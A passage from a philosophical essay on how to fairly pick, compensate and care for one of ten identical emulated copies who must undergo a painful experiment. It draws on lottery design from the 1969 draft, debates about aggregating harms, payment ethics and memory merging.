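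About two weeks later, The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that 13 of the first 48 dates drawn were in November and December and only 3 were in January and February. Fienberg calculated the average draft number for each month, and *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army?* (Johnson, Dawes and Conley, 2020) reproduces his figures. Fair mixing should give each month an average of about 183.5, but January's was 201.2 and December's was 121.5. According to LibreTexts' *The Vietnam War Draft Lottery*, Fienberg also found too few dates from the first four months in the first third drawn, and too few from the last four months in the last third. Fair mixing would produce such a result about 2% of the time.

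Other tests are more conclusive. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, found that 109 of the first 183 dates drawn were from the second half of the year and 74 were from the first half. Fair mixing would produce a gap that large less than once in 2,000 draws.

For the next draw, in July 1970, officials took advice from the statistician John Tukey. Johnson and colleagues describe how the officials used tables of random numbers to decide the order in which to load the capsules. They put dates in one rotating drum and draft numbers in another, then drew a capsule from each to pair a date with a number. Tukey also had them fill the drums with black and white capsules beforehand to see how long thorough mixing took. Starr finds no evidence of bias in the results.

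Tukey recommended combining independent devices because one good device can make up for a bad one. If one person tosses a two-headed coin and another tosses a fair one, the coins still have a 50% chance of matching. Mara's organiser could likewise combine the physical device with the public lottery, and the draw would be fair if either of them was fair.

Adding up numbers that the copies choose themselves is much less safe. Suppose each of ten identical copies names a digit, and the last digit of the total picks who bears the cost, with 0 standing for the tenth copy. If they all name the same digit, the total is a multiple of ten, so the tenth copy loses every time.

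### Verification and objections

People could detect the bias in the 1969 draft lottery because officials had ranked 366 dates. Mara's draw picks one loser, and a fair draw could have picked any of the ten copies, so the result alone can't show whether the odds were equal. In testimony he prepared for the Senate, Tukey wrote that randomness lies in the process and not in "the appearance of a single result". A verifier should therefore test the device before the draw. In 1,000 trial runs, each copy should come up about 100 times. If one came up 140 times, that would be strong evidence of a fault. The verifier also has to confirm that the official draw used the same device, the published list and the announced rule, and happened only once.

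Copies need time to object between the result and the test. The organiser should measure this period in the copies' subjective time, like the length of the test, but it also has to be long enough for the outside verifier, who may run at ordinary human speed. A copy might object that the list left out a willing sibling, that her ticket count was wrong, or that the log shows a second draw. The nine copies who were not picked have little reason to look for such faults, so the one who was picked should have her own adviser with full access to the records.

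The rule should state in advance which faults require a new draw. Otherwise the operator could overlook a serious mistake to keep a result he likes, or cite a spelling error to throw out one he doesn't. Any fault that could have changed someone's odds should void the draw, even if nobody can show that it changed who lost. A new draw may pick the same copy again, but it will do so at the odds she agreed to.

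The loser may also withdraw her consent without disputing the draw. The organiser can't move on to the copy with the second-lowest number unless the published rule allowed for this and that copy still agrees. If the rule didn't allow for it, he has to close a new list. The nine remaining candidates each face an 11.1% risk instead of 10%, so he should tell them the new figure and ask each for consent again.

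## Dividing the burden or compensating the bearer

A fair draw gives all ten copies the same chance of avoiding the test, but the one selected still finishes 50 units below the others. The operator may be able to close that gap by giving each copy a small part of the test, or by having the other nine compensate the one who takes it.

### Ten small doses or one large one

Suppose the operator can give each of the ten copies a tenth of the dose. Whether this helps depends on how the harm rises with the dose. If it rises in proportion, each copy suffers 5 units and the total is still 50. If it rises with the square of the dose, a tenth of the dose does a hundredth of the harm, so each copy suffers 0.5 units and the total falls to 5. If it rises with the square root, a tenth of the dose does nearly a third of the harm, so each copy suffers about 16 units and the total rises to about 158.

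| Method | Harm to each subject | Total harm | Final results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy takes the full dose | 50 | 50 | One at −42, nine at +8 |
| Ten take a tenth, harm proportional to dose | 5 | 50 | All at +3 |
| Ten take a tenth, harm rises with the square | 0.5 | 5 | All at +7.5 |
| Ten take a tenth, harm rises with the square root | 15.8 | 158 | All at −7.8 |

More generally, if harm is proportional to the dose raised to the power *a*, ten small doses cause 50 × 10¹⁻ᵃ units of harm in total. Dividing the test reduces the total only if *a* is greater than 1. Even so, if *a* is above about 0.8, every copy is better off than if the operator cancelled, because her share of the harm is less than the 8 units she gains.

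Harm probably rises steeply with the dose if a small dose is barely noticeable, as with a weak electric current. It rises slowly if most of the harm comes from being a test subject at all. A copy might dread a small shock almost as much as a large one, and dividing the test among ten copies would put all ten through that dread. One willing copy could try a tenth of the dose first and report how bad it was.

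The researchers must also be able to answer their scientific question with the small doses. If the experiment consists of sixty separate one-minute measurements, ten copies could take six minutes each. If the researchers need to know what happens to a mind in its tenth hour of continuous pain, they can't learn it from ten copies that each spend one hour in pain. The operator could start each copy from the state in which the last one finished, but the final copy would then remember all ten hours.

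Smaller doses also usually produce weaker results. If a tenth of the dose has a tenth of the effect and the measurement noise stays the same, the operator needs a hundred copies to match the precision of one full test, because averaging over *n* subjects divides the noise only by √*n*. At 5 units each, a hundred copies would suffer 500 units in total. Using copies from one snapshot reduces this problem because they start out identical.

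When division works, it makes consent easier to get and keep. In the proportional case every copy finishes at +3, and there is no draw whose loser would have a reason to back out. A selfish copy would still prefer to skip her dose and collect the 8 units, but she will take the dose if the operator promises to cancel the experiment unless all ten copies take part.

### Whether many small harms can outweigh a large one

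Nearly any moral theory can accept dividing the test if the total harm stays the same or falls. Theories disagree when dividing it raises the total. Suppose *a* is 0.9, so that each copy suffers 6.3 units and finishes at +1.7. The total harm is then 63 units, compared with 50 if one copy bears the whole test. Scanlon's one-by-one comparison favours dividing the test, since no copy's objection to 6.3 units is as strong as the single bearer's objection to 50. Adding up the harms instead favours leaving the test with one copy.

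Parfit argued that repeatedly refusing to add up small harms makes everyone worse off. *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) quotes a passage in which he imagines a community of just over a million people who would rather spare one person a year of pain than spare each of the others a minute. If they make this choice once for each person, everybody escapes one year of pain but suffers about a million extra minutes, which is nearly two years.

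Mara's copies could make the same mistake over ten tests by splitting every dose. If harm rises with the square root of the dose, each copy would then suffer 158 units in all, compared with 50 if they took turns at the full dose.

A commenter on the post objected that a choice can be harmless when made once but wrong when repeated, just as one dose of Tylenol is fine but fifty in fifty minutes would be dangerous. The post's author replied that the Tylenol doses interact, whereas sparing one person a year of pain imposes the same burden on the others each time. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, conclude from this independence that a single choice must be worth the average of the repeated ones. That seems right about the total value. But if the operator will only ever run one test, the bearer's siblings will never take a turn for her, so she gets none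 of the benefit that turn-taking would have brought.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, uses a series of small steps to defend adding up harms. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. If every step is right, and "worse than" carries over from one step to the next, then some number of headaches is worse than a death. To avoid this conclusion, a critic has to say that one harm somewhere on the list is worse than any number of slightly smaller ones, or deny that "worse than" carries over. Norcross illustrates the problem with the second reply by describing a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Each option is worse than one of the others, so he can't choose rightly.

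Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of us already accept a great harm to one person to spare many people a small one. We think one person's death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and most people would run that risk to avoid a day-long headache.

Some philosophers look for a middle position, called limited aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, would let many people's claims outweigh one person's only if their claims are relevant to hers. On his view, we should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but no number of very minor harms can outweigh a death. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, report a problem Patrick Tomlin found for views that judge relevance by how close two claims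 are in strength. On these views, adding ten people with the same mild impairment to both sides of a choice can reverse which side we should save. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, defends limited aggregation against Joe Horton's similar charge that merging two winning groups can make them lose.

Liao and Lim avoid Tomlin's problem by drawing a fixed line between harms. Harms to capacities that anyone needs for a good life, such as thinking, moving about and having relationships, fall above the line. Harms such as liver spots and hangovers fall below it and never count against a harm above it. Suppose the full dose would leave one copy unable to think clearly for months, while a tenth of it would give each copy the equivalent of a hangover. On Liao and Lim's view, the operator should divide the test even if this greatly increases the total harm. If a tenth of the dose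 also impaired thinking, the operator would have to add up the harms.

### A payment that leaves all ten equal

If the test can't be divided, the copies can still share the burden by compensating the one who takes it. Let *h* be the harm to the bearer, *b* the benefit to each copy and *N* the number of copies. With *h* = 50, *b* = 8 and *N* = 10, an equal division leaves each copy with *b* − *h*/*N*, or +3. Each copy who escapes the test has *b*, so she must give up *h*/*N*, or 5 units. The bearer has *b* − *h*, or −42, so she needs 45 units to reach +3, which the other nine copies' contributions provide.

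The lottery gave every copy a prospect of +3, but with this payment every copy finishes at +3. The payment also removes a selfish bearer's reason to withdraw, because she ends up 3 units better off than if the operator cancelled.

The nine can't transfer wellbeing directly, so they would have to give the bearer something like money or computing time, or do some of her work. Some of the value may be lost in the transfer. If only 60% of what they give up reaches her, each has to give up about 7.8 units, and all ten finish at about +0.2. If less than about 58% reaches her, no compensation can leave all ten better off than cancelling would. Fresh copies have the same tastes, so they can judge what compensation is worth to the bearer far better than strangers could. Somebody outside the group should collect the contributions before the test, because each of the nine will have a selfish reason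 to keep her share once it is over.

An auction among identical copies would still require drawing lots. Each copy names the payment she would accept for taking the test, the lowest bidder takes it, and the other nine split the payment. If the payment is *p*, the bearer finishes at −42 + *p* and each of the others at 8 − *p*/9. These are equal when *p* is 45. At any higher price every copy would rather be the bearer, so each has a reason to bid less than the others, and at any lower price every copy would rather pay. The copies will therefore all bid 45, or all make the same mistake, and the operator has to break the ten-way tie by lot, though at a price of 45 the draw matters much less.

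Copies who have lived apart will make different bids. The lowest bidder may tolerate pain unusually well, which is a good reason to choose her. She may also bid low because she is desperate for computing time, and an operator who controls the supply could cause that desperation.

### What payment cannot do

If the operator forced the test on an unwilling copy and paid her 45 units afterwards, she would also finish at +3, but he would still have wronged her. Schwitzgebel (2023) explains why in *Hedonic Offsetting for Harms to Artificial Intelligence?*, which considers the idea that we may harm a conscious AI if we also give it at least as much pleasure, much as travellers buy carbon offsets for a flight. We don't accept this between people. Somebody who steals $1,000 from a colleague has still wronged her even if he gives it back. Parents who have given their child eight very happy years can't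 then hand him to a torturer and justify it by saying that his life has been good on the whole.

A harm can be easier to justify if the benefit is impossible without it. Schwitzgebel's example is a rescuer who cracks somebody's ribs while giving CPR. An experimenter might say the same about the bearer's 8 units of benefit, since the research requires pain, but the pain doesn't have to be hers. The other nine copies get the same 8 units without feeling any pain.

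Schwitzgebel allows modest offsets. If you have recently done your neighbours a huge favour, they can hardly complain when your party runs half an hour late. Similarly, someone who has given an AI a life of immense joy may perhaps insist on a moderately unpleasant task in return. This reasoning might excuse the milder test, which causes 4 units of pain, but surely not the full one.

Bradley and Saad add that a benefit to one person can't make up for a wrong to another. A thief doesn't make up for a theft by giving a present to a stranger. By the same reasoning, the 72 units that the other nine copies gain don't compensate the bearer, and neither does a pleasant life for a new copy from the same snapshot.

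Utilitarians can reply that an act may be right even if nobody compensates the person it harms. Robert Nozick objected that a person used in this way "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Chappell and Meissner answer that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts uncompensated costs. But taxes take money, and few supporters of redistribution would let a government inflict pain on some people to benefit others. Chappell and Meissner also hold that a harm outweighed by a larger benefit is still regrettable for the sake of the person who suffers it.

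A payment that the bearer accepts beforehand differs from compensation for a test she never agreed to. Suppose one shopkeeper sells a coat for $100, and another gets $100 from a thief who took an identical coat. Both receive the same amount, but only the second has a complaint. If the bearer currently consents to the test on condition that she receives 45 units, the payment is part of what she agreed to. If she never consented, the operator owes her the payment because he has wronged her, and his willingness to pay did not give him the right to run the test.

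Repayment also requires somebody to receive it. If the test kills the bearer, repaying a sibling or a restored backup compensates her only if that copy is her, which the accounts of identity don't settle. Severe damage can cause a similar problem, because extra computing time is worth little to a copy who can no longer enjoy it.

If the test changes the bearer's character so much that she is only weakly connected to her earlier self, Parfit's view of identity suggests that later benefits may compensate her only in part. The operator should therefore compensate her soon, as she experiences time. If the test is lethal, he would have to compensate her beforehand, perhaps with some extra months of good life, or let her choose a cause to receive the compensation. Bostrom and Shulman think there is at least a case that people benefit when their wishes are carried out after they die.

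### Whether the payment could be too high

Medical researchers often pay healthy volunteers, and ethicists disagree about how much they should offer. The Belmont Report (1979), a founding document of American research ethics, treats an excessive reward as undue influence. People who object to large payments fear that volunteers will overlook dangers that would otherwise put them off. In 1999 Neal Dickert and Christine Grady recommended paying roughly the wage for other unskilled work, with extra for unpleasant procedures. Others object that researchers who pay too little exploit people who have few other ways to earn money.

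Ezekiel Emanuel argued in 2004 that the fear of undue inducement is largely misplaced. An offer is undue only if it leads somebody to take an unreasonable risk, and a review committee should already have rejected any study that carries one. This is a good reply if the committee has judged the risk correctly, but it would be less reassuring for the first painful experiments on emulations, when no committee would have much experience.

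The equalising payment is unlikely to tempt a copy into a bad decision, because it leaves the bearer no better off than her siblings, but an offer of 200 units might. The operator could check for this by describing the test to two nearly identical copies, mentioning the money to only one, and asking both how painful they expect the test to be. If the copy who knows about the money expects less pain, the offer is distorting her judgement.

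The form of payment may matter more than the amount. If a copy will stop running unless she earns more computing time, offering her that time works as a threat. Bradley and Saad doubt that a company could pay an emulation like Emma fairly just by putting the market wage into an account, since she has had no chance to look for other work and can't easily reach the money. They compare her to a prisoner, who is better off with pay than without it but may still be exploited. The operator should therefore pay the bearer with something she controls, in addition to the running time he owes every copy.

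### What the operator owes the bearer

Paying the bearer doesn't free the operator from looking after her. He owes her at least the following, during the test and afterwards:

- **Pain relief.** He should block any pain that the experiment doesn't need, and all of it once the last measurement is over.
- **A means of stopping.** She needs a signal that she can give even in severe pain, and an outsider should be able to stop the test for her. If she runs a thousand times faster than the person watching, a one-second delay costs her nearly 17 minutes, so he should slow her down or automate the stop. She should keep her payment if she stops early, or she will have a reason to endure more than she can bear.
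- **Running time.** He should keep running her on at least the same terms as her siblings, with enough time to recover.
- **Repair.** He should pay for treating any damage. He can't try the treatment on a damaged duplicate of her without creating a second patient, who would need to consent and would have the same claims to care.
- **A say over her future.** She should decide whether to go on running, pause or end her life, and what happens to her saved states.

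Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes similar choices for AI systems that may have moral status. A developer could let a system stop for good, store it and promise to run it later in better circumstances, or "retire" it immediately to a pleasant environment, perhaps at a slow speed to save money. The last two options follow the principle that anyone you bring to life should have some option besides working for you and dying. A copy who has just been through the experiment has an especially strong claim to retirement.

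Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of an advanced AI whenever a run ends, and suggest that about 0.1% of the budget might be reasonable to spend on this. Later generations could then revive and compensate minds that their makers had treated badly. Forethought proposes that AI companies set aside money for systems that worked for them involuntarily. Such a fund could also pay a bearer whose laboratory had gone bankrupt. The operator should clearly label any state saved during the test, so that nobody loads it without pain relief already running.

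### Merging the bearer's memories into the other copies

The other nine copies might offer to share the test afterwards by taking on the bearer's memories of it. Nobody knows whether engineers could merge memories between emulations, and merging would probably get harder as the copies diverged. But even a perfect merger would not divide the harm. Suppose again that 40 of the 50 units are pain during the test and 10 are nightmares afterwards. The bearer has already felt the 40. If each of the other nine has the nightmares too, the total harm rises from 50 to 140. The bearer might be less lonely among siblings who know what she went through, but her comfort would have to be worth 90 units to make up for their nightmares.

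The operator could go further and merge all ten copies into one. The merged copy would remember both the test and nine lives without it, and she would also benefit from the research. She could look back on the test as other people look back on a visit to the dentist. But the ten copies would no longer have separate lives, and a copy who valued hers might see the merger as a kind of death. The merger also wouldn't help the bearer during the test, when she was the only one in pain.

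Any merger needs the current consent of every copy involved. The bearer has to agree because the memories are hers, and she may not want nine other people to have them. Each recipient has to agree because the memories may hurt her, and a majority can't consent for a sibling who refuses.

Recipients can't know beforehand what the memories will do to them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it, as one safeguard against harmful changes to digital minds. The operator could save a willing recipient's state, merge the memories into her, and later ask the saved version to judge the result. But by then the merged copy would be a competent person with her own view on whether to undo the change. Before starting, the operator should promise to keep both versions running if they disagree, and should try the merger with one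 recipient before offering it to the other eight.
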